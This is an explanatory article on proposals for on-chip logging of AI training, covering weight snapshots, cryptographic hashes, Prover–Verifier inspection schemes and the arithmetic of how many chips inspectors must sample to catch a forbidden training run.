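# On-chip logging of AI training activity and weight snapshots for later audit

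## What would inspectors want to check, and what would a chip record?

On-chip logging is a proposed way to check whether a company or state has followed rules on training large AI models. The chips that do the training would keep a record, in most designs a cryptographic fingerprint of the numbers in their memory at random moments. Inspectors would later compare that record with the operator's own account of the training run. The founding design comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a Harvard paper that draws partly on nuclear inspections.

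So far the idea consists of designs, calculations and some experiments. Ansari (2026) graded twenty hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those a treaty would need most, including cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature. Experts disagree about whether rival states could ever rely on such hardware. Estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

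### Two runs that look alike from outside

A large training run needs hundreds or thousands of specialized chips, a building that can power and cool them, and weeks or months of time. An outsider can find all of that but cannot see what the operator is training. Training a coding assistant may take the same building, chips and electricity as training a tool for breaking into computer networks. Shavit points out that the two runs differ at most in their code and data. He compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how the operator configures them and how long they run.

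Instruments outside the chips can also help inspectors a little. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current a chip draws and flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was doing forbidden training rather than idling or running inference (using a finished model to answer requests). Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated power readings for a whole facility and caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. Such methods could detect violations at a site where all training is forbidden. They help much less where some training is allowed, because an approved run and a forbidden one can draw power in the same way.

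Regulators currently rely on figures that developers report themselves. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train. A US order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means of confirming developers' figures.

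### How a large training run works

The models in question are neural networks: long chains of arithmetic whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training starts from random weights. The chips take a batch of examples from the training data, measure how far the model's predictions miss (the loss), and work out how much the loss would rise if each weight rose a little. That list of slopes is the gradient. They then move every weight slightly the other way:

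$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, g(W_t, D_t)$$

Here $W_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $D_t$ for the batch, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for a small step size that the engineers choose. Each such update is called a gradient step, and a large run takes thousands or millions of them. Most real runs also keep running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state, so resuming a run partway through requires that state as well as the weights.

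The equation shows why weights can serve as evidence. Rerunning the training with the same random seed, settings and batches, in the same order, produces almost the same weights, with small differences caused by hardware noise. Training on different data produces different weights, and nobody would arrive at the original weights by accident. Shavit estimates that even if every weight on a single chip is rounded to one bit, far more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ combinations are possible.

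The largest models do not fit on one chip. A chip keeps the data it is working on in high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory mounted next to the processor. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, has 80 gigabytes of it. Chinchilla, the 2022 DeepMind language model in Shavit's title, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, before counting any optimizer state. Engineers therefore split the weights into shards and put one on each chip, so each chip holds an up-to-date shard after every gradient step. From time to time the operator also saves the whole model to disk, usually with the optimizer state, so that the run can restart after a crash. This copy is called a checkpoint and may take up terabytes.

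The size of a training run is usually measured by its compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Shavit puts an H100 at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ a day. At that rate, the $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP used to train Chinchilla would take one chip about 6,700 days, or nineteen chips a year. The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP comes to roughly 116,000 chip-days, or 1,160 chips for a hundred days. Real clusters need longer because chips sit idle part of the time until other chips finish their work.

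### What a hash commits to

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 returns 32 bytes whether the input is a word or a terabyte. The word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the output, or to find two inputs with the same output. An operator who hands over a hash today has therefore committed to the data behind it (the preimage). When the operator later produces the preimage, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the original hash, which substituted data would not. Until then, the recipient learns next to nothing about the content unless it is guessable, like a public web page, in which case the recipient can hash guesses until one matches. Designers guard against this by mixing a secret random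 number into the data before hashing it.

Hashes in a training log cannot show that two sets of weights are nearly equal, because changing the last digit of one weight produces an unrelated hash. To compare a logged point in training with a slightly noisy rerun, an inspector needs the weights themselves, so the operator has to keep them.

A Merkle tree lets one hash stand for many separate pieces of data. With eight shards, the operator hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until a single hash, the root, is left. To prove that shard 3 is included, the operator provides the shard and three hashes: the hash of shard 4, the combined hash for shards 1 and 2, and the combined hash for shards 5 to 8. The inspector can recompute the root from these without seeing the other seven shards. The proof grows very slowly with the number of pieces, and for a million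 pieces it needs only twenty hashes besides the piece itself. An operator could therefore commit to a huge dataset or a whole checkpoint with a 32-byte root and reveal single pieces on request.

### The Prover, the Verifier and the covert adversary

The literature borrows two terms from computer security. The Prover is the company or state that runs the chips and must show that it kept the rules. The Verifier is the regulator, rival state or international body that checks. Shavit considers both governments overseeing companies within their borders, where they can demand records and punish violations, and states overseeing one another. For the second case he cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for certainty about American missiles.

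Shavit assumes that the Prover is a covert adversary, which may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. The term comes from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), which placed it between two older assumptions in cryptography. A semi-honest party follows the procedure but may try to learn more than it should, and protocols that assume this are efficient but give weak guarantees. A malicious party may do anything, and protocols that protect against it are inefficient. Aumann and Lindell thought that much of business, politics and diplomacy lies in between, with parties that would cheat only if they could avoid exposure. In their definition, the honest side detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor.

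The required detection probability ε depends on the stakes. If the Prover gains $G$ from an undetected violation and loses $L$ if exposed, cheating has a negative expected value once ε exceeds $G/(G+L)$. If the loss is nine times the gain, a detection chance just above 10% is enough. If the two are equal, the Verifier needs better than even odds. Detection would have to be nearly certain to deter a state that cared far more about a forbidden model than about any sanction. This reasoning does not cover a state willing to break the agreement openly.

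Still, the assumption is very useful because it lets the Verifier check only a sample of the computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) relies on this assumption for deployed models. The paper estimates that checking enough samples to catch a Prover that misreports some percentage of its computation would take tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however large the Prover's total output.

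### Which rules a log might serve

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) at the policy institute RAND, argues that rules with very different aims pose much the same problem. The Verifier has to establish which models, data and code the Prover used, and can then run whatever tests the rule calls for. The table uses examples from this paper and from Shavit.

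| Kind of rule | Example | What the Verifier must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ceiling | No run above a set number of FLOP without approval | Size of the model, amount of data, number of steps |
| Limit on data | No code for cyberattacks in the training text | The data, or the results of tests on them |
| Limit on method | At most a set share of steps by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Code and settings |
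| Capability threshold | No further training once a model passes an agreed score | Full weights at several checkpoints, to run the test |
| Combined rule | A model with more than X FLOP of reinforcement learning on code must stay below score Y | All of the above |
| Reporting duty | The operator declares every large run | That no large run is missing |

A Prover can show what it did by opening its files, but the reporting duty also requires it to show that it did nothing else, and for that it has to account for the time of all its chips. Most of the other rules depend on this accounting too, since a Prover can comply in every declared run and break the ceiling in an undeclared one.

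Scale limits all of these checks. Baker and colleagues define a large use of compute as one that would take thousands of high-end chips several months, and they do not claim to detect anything much smaller. Their scope includes a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but may not include a rule about all of it, since a Prover could break that rule with a little extra training on the side. Logs also cannot show whether a rule is a good one. Shavit notes that nobody can yet reliably predict a finished model's capabilities from the size of its training run.

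### Shavit's scheme, and one violating run

Shavit's scheme has three parts. Firmware on the chip (the low-level software that controls the hardware) occasionally records the weight shard in memory. At the data center, the Prover keeps a training transcript for every run, containing the code and settings, the random seed, the data in order, and the checkpoints. Governments track the supply chain with a register of who owns which chip, so that the Verifier knows where to look.

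Suppose a treaty forbids unapproved runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and a company secretly spends twice that on one model, using 2,000 registered H100s. At full speed the run takes about 116 days. The firmware interrupts each chip at random moments, copies its shard of the model's weights and stores a hash of the copy. At one snapshot every ten days, the rate in Shavit's worked examples, each chip logs about a dozen. Only snapshots from the second half of the run can incriminate the company, since it could lawfully have stopped at $10^{25}$ FLOP.

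Inspectors then draw chips at random from the register, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read out the hashes. For every hash, the company must supply a transcript of a run that leads to that shard. This applies to small runs too, because a single shard doesn't reveal the size of the run it came from. The true transcript shows a run at twice the ceiling, and refusal counts as a sign of guilt, as it would in a financial audit. The company's remaining option is a false transcript, which might claim that the shard was only the random starting point of a run that had barely begun. The Verifier tests such claims by re-running samples of the declared training. To protect its secrets, the company first gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript, and the two sides do the checking on a trusted cluster, a small isolated set of machines that both accept.

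Shavit presents this as a high-level design and a list of unsolved problems. He thinks a reliable test for false transcripts is a long way off.

### Four kinds of record

At each snapshot, Shavit's chips would produce a full copy of the shard and a 32-byte hash of it. The copy, which can run to tens of gigabytes, goes into the Prover's storage. The hash either stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write, or goes with the chip's signature to a server that the Verifier trusts. The Verifier needs both, because the Prover could swap the stored copy for another if there were no hash to check it against, and without the copy there would be nothing to compare with a rerun. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a variant in which a separate tamper-resistant processor beside the AI chip saves the memory snapshots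 and helps to compare them with the declared work.

A data commitment locks in a record of what went into the run. Shavit suggests that the firmware log a hash of the settings and training batches before the first step. At that point the Prover cannot know what weights a later snapshot will record, so it cannot tailor a false list of data to fit them. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe software that logs an entry for every gradient step. Each entry contains a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. A signed chain links each entry to the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. They tested the method on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. Their aim is to let researchers prove honest claims about their own models. The log covers only the runs to which the trainer attaches the software, so a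 company could train a second model without it and leave no trace in the log.

Certificates describe a whole job. In the version that Baker and colleagues outline, the chips sign a statement that a given model came from given code and data. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a much narrower software example, a platform that runs a submitted training job and signs hashes of what it used and produced. So far it covers classification and regression on tables and images. Certifying a job on the Prover's own chips is harder. The chip's system software would have to check that the memory areas the Prover labels as weights hold the weights, even if the Prover has disguised them. It would also need a tamper-resistant count of certificates so that the Prover could not secretly discard one. With a snapshot, inspectors can do most of that interpretation months later.

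## How would a chip take a snapshot of its weights?

Every AI chip in a data center works next to an ordinary processor, the host, which loads programs and data onto it. In Shavit's procedure, the chip's firmware takes the snapshot, running at a lower level than the Prover's training code, and the host only moves the large copy off the chip. The firmware must be able to interrupt the chip's work, read its memory, run code on its main processor and sign messages with a secret key inside the chip. Some chips lack the hardware to prove remotely which firmware they are running. Shavit suggests permanently joining such a chip to a host processor that has this hardware, and letting the host direct the logging.

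### The procedure

A snapshot would go like this:

1. At every clock cycle there is a very small chance that the firmware raises an interrupt. When it does, the chip briefly freezes.
2. The firmware copies the regions of high-bandwidth memory that hold the weight shard and sends the copy to the host, which saves it in the Prover's own long-term storage.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the same regions, using a publicly agreed hash function.
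4. It writes the hash into permanent memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to, or it signs the hash and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts.
5. The chip goes back to work. If the hash went to a server, the chip first waits for the server to confirm receipt.

Shavit expects hashing tens of gigabytes to add little overhead, as long as the firmware can use the chip's main processor. The freeze presumably has to stop outside traffic as well as the chip's own work, because network cards can access a chip's memory without going through its processor. If a network card wrote to the weight region after the firmware had copied it but before the firmware had hashed it, an honest Prover would have a copy that did not match its own log.

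Current chips already contain small processors that might be able to take the snapshots. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) surveys candidates for a related proposal, in which a dedicated monitoring processor shares a tamper-evident enclosure with the AI chip. Nvidia's chips reportedly have between 10 and 40 small control cores each. Some of these run the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the host and has full access to the chip, including its memory controllers. The designs are proprietary, and the chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so Nvidia would probably have to write the logging code itself or help a great deal. Memory makers are also trying to build processors into high-bandwidth memory. Petrie and Aarne think these could take snapshots too, since they would be next to the data.

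A separate card in the same server can also read an AI chip's memory, but those reads pass through several components, and a sophisticated Prover may be able to fake them. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's version of Confidential Computing, a hardware mode that isolates a workload from the rest of the machine, also blocked such reads. A snapshot that the chip takes of itself avoids both problems, although the Verifier then has to trust the chip.

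### Why the moment has to be unpredictable

If the Prover knew when a snapshot was due, it could swap the real weights for fake ones first. Moving all of an H100's memory to the host takes a little over a second, so a minute's notice would be enough. The Prover could load a shard from a harmless model that it had really trained, let the firmware record that shard, and restore the real one a few seconds later. The harmless model would have a genuine transcript, so every later check would succeed.

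If a chip decides at random on every clock cycle whether to take a snapshot, the Prover can never be sure that a coming period will be free of snapshots. For a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second to take one snapshot every ten days on average, the chance on any one cycle must be about one in 860 trillion. The gaps between snapshots vary a lot, but a chip that took one a minute ago is as likely to take another in the next hour as a chip that has taken none for a month. If the chip instead took one snapshot at a random moment in every ten-day window, the Prover would know after each snapshot that the rest of the window was safe, which would be five days on average. How often chips should take snapshots on average depends on the number of inspections and how much time the pauses take.

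The firmware also needs a source of randomness that the Prover cannot predict or influence, because a Prover that could predict it would know the snapshot schedule. Petrie and Aarne list a secure random number generator among the requirements for their monitoring processor.

Shavit considers letting a central server that the Verifier trusts decide when to take snapshots, which might allow fewer of them. But the Prover controls the network between the server and the chip, so it could delay the server's signal until it had swapped the weights. If each chip picks its own snapshot times at random, the Prover has no signal to delay and cannot use a snapshot on one chip to predict the next one elsewhere in the cluster.

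### Where the hash goes

Keeping the hash on the chip takes almost no space. At 32 bytes each and one snapshot every ten days, a year of entries is little more than a kilobyte. Shavit recommends this option for chips in secure data centers that have no connection to the outside world. But inspectors need physical access to the chip to read the log, and the entries may be lost if the chip burns out.

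Sending the hash to a server puts the record beyond the Prover's reach within seconds. The chip stays frozen until the server confirms receipt, because otherwise the Prover could block the outgoing message and carry on training. If the Prover does block it, the other chips in a synchronized run may have to wait for the frozen chip, which could stall the whole run.

But the same arrangement gives the Verifier some power, since a server that stopped sending confirmations, by accident or on purpose, could halt the Prover's training. Baker and colleagues describe a similar scheme, offline licensing, in which chips regularly report what they have done and lose some functions if no confirmation arrives in time. They warn that such enforcement tools could be used against the Prover and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

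The Prover would also want to be sure that only hashes left the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) addresses this in a design for logging a data center's network traffic. An optical splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the Prover its own copy of every bit that reaches the Verifier. Another part of the device changes the timing of the messages so that nobody can hide information in the gaps between them. The same precautions could presumably protect hashes that come from chips. In that design, both sides also record when each hash arrives, so neither can dispute its date. A hash that stays on the chip has a reliable date only if the chip has a clock that the Prover cannot reset.

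Scher and Thiergart rate on-chip weight logging as moderately feasible after one to five years of development. They think it would add more security on chips with strong protections but would probably still be worth trying on existing ones.

### What the hash fixes

A genuine log entry shows that certain memory regions on one chip held a specific set of bytes at one moment, but not that those bytes were weights.

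When the Verifier asks for the weight snapshot that a log entry refers to, the Prover brings it to the trusted cluster, where a program hashes it and checks the result against the log. If the snapshot is gone, the entry is useless, because hardware noise would prevent even an honest Prover from recreating the exact bytes by repeating the training.

So the Prover has to keep its copies for a long time. The network design by Cankaya and colleagues also requires the Prover to store all the hashed data for as long as the agreement lasts or for as long as it wants to be able to prove compliance. The Verifier can ask about any record at any time.

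To the Verifier, an accidental disk failure would look just like a deliberate deletion. Shavit treats refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, but an agreement would also need some tolerance for accidents, and probably a duty to keep spare copies. When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier first ask for clarification. It could then move to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. The firmware could also hash the region in blocks and join the hashes in a Merkle tree, so that the Verifier could still check the rest of the copy if one block were corrupted. With a single hash, one corrupted block would make the whole copy useless.

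### Finding the weights in memory

To the firmware, the chip's memory is a long row of bytes, only some of which are weights. In a common training setup, a chip that holds a shard of 4 billion weights stores an 8-gigabyte working copy, at two bytes per weight, and another 8 gigabytes of gradients. Many updates are too small to register at that precision, so the software applies them to a more precise copy, which takes 16 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, which take another 32 gigabytes. Together these fill 64 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, and intermediate results take up much of the rest. Where each of these is stored depends on the training program. An agreement would also have to specify which copy of the weights counts for the snapshot.

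In Shavit's first solution, the firmware logs the memory regions that the Prover says contain the weights at each snapshot, along with a copy of the compiled code on the chip. Inspectors can later match that code to source code the Prover supplies and work out where the program puts its weights. If the Prover had pointed the firmware at a decoy, the code should show the training updates going somewhere else. The Prover may want to keep its source code secret, so this check would need the same protections as the transcript. Shavit adds that developers could change the standard tools for compiling training programs to make the memory layout easier to check.

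His second solution is to approve the code before training begins. A server that the Verifier trusts would confirm that the program keeps its weights in a particular region and sign the program, and the firmware would refuse to run unsigned code. Shavit compares this to Apple's App Store, which makes sure that iPhones run only signed programs. He calls approval in advance the more invasive option. A research team might change its code many times a day and would need a new signature each time. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar system of approving individual workloads, and they think this may be hard for the Verifier without substantial access to the Prover's algorithms.

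### Declarations and workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose another way to get the same information. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, would ensure that both the AI chips and their hosts always run software from an agreed list. When the Prover loads a job, it attaches a declaration in a fixed format that gives the type of job (training or inference) and the memory locations or data packets that will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The Prover doesn't need to declare the code separately, because it has to load the code anyway.

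The system software then checks whether the declaration is true. It can look at how the code is organized and how data move around while the job runs. During training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine values across the cluster in an operation known as all-reduce, and the weights are involved in it. A region that the Prover had labeled as weights but that played no part in this traffic would be suspicious. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking that training code has the ordinary structure of gradient descent:

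$$g_i = \nabla_W L\big(f_{W_i}(X_i)\big), \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \ldots, g_i)$$

Here $f_{W_i}$ is the model with its current weights, $X_i$ is a batch of data, $L$ is the loss and $g_i$ is the resulting gradient. The update rule $u$ turns the gradients so far into a change in the weights. It would have to be short, perhaps under 10,000 characters of code. Adam and most other common optimizers fit this form. In such a program, the weights have to be whatever $u$ changes and $f$ then reads, so a false label is harder to defend. Code in this form may run slowly, so the Prover might also submit the fast version it actually uses. The Verifier would then check that the two give similar results. But a snapshot would come from the fast version, so someone would still have to match the weights in one program to those in the other.

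The system software could run these checks itself during the job. Or the Verifier could run its own tests using Confidential Computing, which would keep the tests secret from the Prover and the Prover's data secret from the Verifier. The system software could also sign a log of the data and leave the testing until later, which is close to Shavit's approach. After the checks, the chips can sign the workload certificate. Besides a model's origin, the certificate could cover text the model produced from certain inputs, or the results of required safety tests.

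The main weakness is that a Prover could try to defeat the checks by disguising its weights, for instance by storing them in scrambled form and unscrambling them just before use. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem for on-chip verification. Delaying the checks helps because the tests can improve in the meantime. Baker and colleagues make the same point about saved programs, which the Verifier could analyze again with better methods. This might deter a Prover even if it knows that today's methods are unreliable.

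### Why not just look at what goes in and out?

Baker and colleagues conclude that a Verifier has to collect evidence of what happens inside a cluster. It would be much simpler to log only what enters and leaves, and to treat the input as training data and the output as the finished weights, but they explain that this fails because a Prover could disguise both. It could make forbidden training text look like, say, weather measurements and have its program decode it inside the cluster, and it could hide the finished weights in a file that looks like simulation results. A cluster can also generate its own training data, which then never cross the boundary.

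Cankaya and colleagues' design works at the boundary, where it hashes everything that enters or leaves. The Prover must later show that its declared jobs account for that traffic, and a rerun on separate machines is used to confirm it. The design aims to stop the Prover from getting the results of a secret job out, but they note that it does not directly prevent the job from running.

### Chips that are not training anything

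Some data-center chips run climate models or other scientific programs that have no weights. Shavit sees no simple way for the firmware to tell these programs apart from training, and he calls this a harder problem than finding the weights. One idea is for every chip to occasionally save a snapshot of its memory and code, so that inspectors could work out later whether the snapshot came from a large training run. The firmware would also not need to find the weights when it takes the snapshot, but in the example above each snapshot would take up 80 gigabytes, compared with 8 for the working copy of the weights. Inference is easier to handle because a finished model's weights are also in memory, and the firmware could record them in the same way.

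Shavit would exempt some chips from the logging firmware until someone finds a reliable way to recognize large-scale training. He would also like to exempt chips used for teaching and small research projects, where the burden would be too great. The Verifier would then have assurance only about the chips that the Prover had agreed to have monitored, but could press for a larger share of chips to be monitored over time.

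### Awkward moments and missing weights

A snapshot at a random moment will sometimes catch the chip halfway through changing its weights. Nobody has reported trying this on a real training run, so the consequences described here are inferred. If a gradient step takes ten seconds and the chip spends the last 0.2 seconds writing the new weights, about 2% of snapshots would contain some weights from before the step and some from after it. The hash would be valid, but the copy would not match the model at any single step. An inspector could probably deal with this by recomputing the weights for both steps and checking that every logged value is close to its value at one step or the other.

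The firmware could wait until the update finished, but if it relied on the Prover's program to signal this, a dishonest Prover could delay the signal long enough to swap the weights. It seems safer to record the memory as it is and sort out the mix of old and new weights later.

The Prover's checkpoints need the optimizer's running averages, but the on-chip snapshot can omit them, because the rerun starts from a checkpoint and only has to arrive at the logged weights. Recording them would still make cheating harder, because the averages depend on recent gradients and a false account of the run would have to produce the right averages as well as the right weights. Baker and colleagues list reproducible optimizer states among possible tests for false declarations. In the example above, though, the averages take up four times as much space as the working weights.

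A snapshot can also miss weights that are off the chip. Shavit's firmware reads only the chip's high-bandwidth memory, but some training software saves space there by keeping part of the model or the optimizer state in the host's memory. The chip still has to fetch weights before it can calculate with them, so a random snapshot would probably catch some of them, depending on how long they stay on the chip. A Prover could deliberately move them off the chip sooner, but an H100's connection to its host is roughly fifty times slower than its own memory, so training would slow down a lot. The approved system software that Baker and colleagues want on the hosts could presumably record the hosts' memory too.

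### Has anyone built it?

There appears to be no working chip or prototype that takes weight snapshots in this way. In April 2026, Ansari classed Shavit's scheme as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. A similar recent design by Cankaya and colleagues also has the Prover keep the data behind a set of hashes, but it records network traffic and exists only as a specification. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype for their own proposal, which measures a chip's power use and does not read its memory.

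Software has come further. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on signed records of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's approach, security keys in the processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and another key signs any code or data loaded afterwards. An auditor with the full logs can then check that the software ran as claimed. But a developer could leave this software out of a run, as with Liu and Sharma's.

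Much of the hardware groundwork remains to be done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends early research to examine whether firmware updates could turn the processors already inside AI hardware into secure monitors, and to design ways to log accurately what the chips do.

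## How often must chips record, and how many must be inspected?

Inspectors cannot inspect every chip, and in Shavit's design they don't need to, because a single chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run can expose the run. The Verifier must draw enough chips at random to be fairly sure of finding one. That number depends on the size of the run, how many chips the Prover owns and how often each chip records.

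### The sampling formula

Shavit's calculation uses these quantities:

- $C$, the number of chips the Prover owns
- $a$, the FLOP that one chip can do in a day
- $H$, the threshold in FLOP above which the rule applies
- $T$, the number of days the forbidden work lasts
- $T_m$, the monitoring period: the Verifier wants to catch a run within $T_m$ days of its end
- $f$, the snapshot rate, meaning the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day
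- $p$, the chance of detection that the Verifier wants
- $s$, the number of chips it inspects in each monitoring period

The calculation counts only work after the first $H$ FLOP, because earlier snapshots cannot incriminate the Prover. Its detection guarantee applies only if the run continues for at least another $H$ FLOP, reaching twice the threshold.

Doing $H$ FLOP in $T$ days takes at least $H/(aT)$ chips, so a randomly drawn chip took part with probability $H/(aTC)$. It also has to hold a snapshot. When events happen independently at a steady average rate $f$, the chance of seeing none in $T_m$ days is $e^{-fT_m}$, so the chance of at least one snapshot is $1-e^{-fT_m}$. Multiplying the two gives the chance $q$ that one inspection reveals the run:

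$$q = \frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right)$$

All $s$ inspections in a period miss the run with probability $(1-q)^s$. A run of $T$ days spans $T/T_m$ periods, so it escapes altogether with probability $(1-q)^{sT/T_m}$. The Verifier wants this to be at most $1-p$, which means

$$s \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}\cdot\frac{T_m}{T}$$

When $q$ is small, $\log(1-q)$ is almost exactly $-q$ and the length of the run cancels out. The number of inspections per year is then roughly

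$$N \approx \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-p}}{1-e^{-fT_m}}\cdot\frac{365\,aC}{H}$$

The last fraction is the number of threshold-size runs that the Prover's chips could do in a year at full speed. In Shavit's example, chips take one snapshot every ten days ($f = 0.1$), the monitoring period is 30 days and the Verifier wants a 90% chance of detection. The first fraction is then about 2.4, so the Verifier needs about 2.4 inspections a year for every such run the chips could do.

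Suppose the Prover owns 100,000 H100s and $H$ is $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the projected compute for a version of Chinchilla with 280 billion weights. That much compute in 30 days takes about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. About 95% of those chips log a snapshot, so one inspection reveals the run with probability 3.6%. The exact formula requires 62.3 inspections every 30 days, or 758 a year. Shavit's table gives 771 because it uses the approximate formula. The two formulas agree for a run spread over a whole year.

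| Run | $H$ (FLOP) | H100-days | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips, Shavit's table | The same by the exact formula, 30-day run | Among 10 million chips, Shavit's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ | 3,640 | 24,300 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ | 6,670 | 13,300 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | $2.56 \times 10^{24}$ | 29,600 | 2,980 | 2,970 | 299,000 |
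| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 115,000 | 771 | 758 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ | 1.47 million | 60 | 45 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ | 150 million | too few chips | too few chips | 58 |

Detecting smaller training runs requires inspecting a larger share of chips. If the threshold were the size of the original Chinchilla, the Verifier would have to inspect 13% of the Prover's chips every year, compared with 0.8% for the 280-billion-weight version.

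The Verifier also has to choose the detection probability $p$. A 99% chance of detection takes twice as many inspections as a 90% chance, and a 50% chance takes less than a third as many as 90%. By the deterrence rule from Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary model, 90% should deter a Prover whose gain from cheating is less than nine times its loss if exposed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data). In its example, the provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks of the computation, and a customer who checks ten has a 65% chance of noticing. The paper also relies on deterrence, since a provider caught once would lose its customers' trust for good.

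The 90% chance of detecting the Prover covers only inspections made by the end of the run. The log entries stay on the chips afterward, so another 30 days of inspections at the same rate would cut its chance of escape from 10% to 1%, as long as the Prover still had the chips.

### How often chips should record

Shavit wants the snapshot rate as low as possible, because each snapshot pauses the chip and uses storage. But the rate can't fall far before inspections become less useful. At one snapshot every hundred days ($f = 0.01$), a chip that worked on the run for 30 days holds a snapshot with probability 26%, down from 95%. The Verifier then needs about 2,830 inspections a year in the example, up from 772. With a snapshot every day, nearly every chip in the run would hold one, but the number of inspections would fall only from 772 to 733.

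The figure of 3.7 applies to short runs. The formula gives every chip only the chance of holding a snapshot that it had after the first monitoring period, but chips keep collecting snapshots over a longer run. If the forbidden work lasted a year and inspectors came at the end of each month, about 77% of the inspected chips from the run would hold a snapshot on average even at the lower rate, so the Verifier would need only about 30% more inspections. A low rate therefore mostly helps a Prover with enough chips to finish quickly.

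### A frontier run today

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI computing, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Companies rarely publish such figures, so larger runs may exist. Some of the estimates are also rough. Epoch AI labels its figure of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true value was probably between $5 \times 10^{25}$ and $2 \times 10^{26}$. The number of inspections is inversely proportional to $H$, so it could vary fourfold across that range.

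For a 90% chance of catching a run of Grok 4's size, the Verifier must set $H$ at half that size, $2.5 \times 10^{26}$. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. If the Verifier could sample from all of them, it would need about 4,600 inspections a year.

Shavit's value for $a$ now looks too low, however. He uses the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, $10^{15}$ FLOP a second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives $1.979 \times 10^{15}$ for 8-bit numbers, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, major AI labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training. A Prover that trains in 8 bits needs about half the chip time for the same number of operations and leaves about half as many snapshots, so the Verifier needs about twice as many inspections. The formula also assumes that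 every chip always works at full speed, which makes its estimate of the inspections needed too high. A run that averaged half of full speed would take twice the chip time, so the Verifier would need about half as many inspections to find it.

| Chips to draw from | Smallest run caught with 90% probability | Inspections a year, 16-bit | Inspections a year, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 770 | 1,530 |
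| 15 million H100-equivalents (January 2026) | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 4,600 | 9,100 |
| 15 million H100-equivalents | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 115,000 | 227,000 |
| 39 million H100-equivalents | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 11,900 | 23,600 |
| 39 million H100-equivalents | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 298,000 | 590,000 |

The last two rows assume that computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, the recent rate reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, a fixed threshold takes more inspections to enforce every year. Shavit expected this, and also pointed out that better algorithms would let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so $H$ would have to come down as well. However, Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the stock of chips. If both trends continue, a Verifier concerned only with the largest runs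 will need fewer inspections each year.

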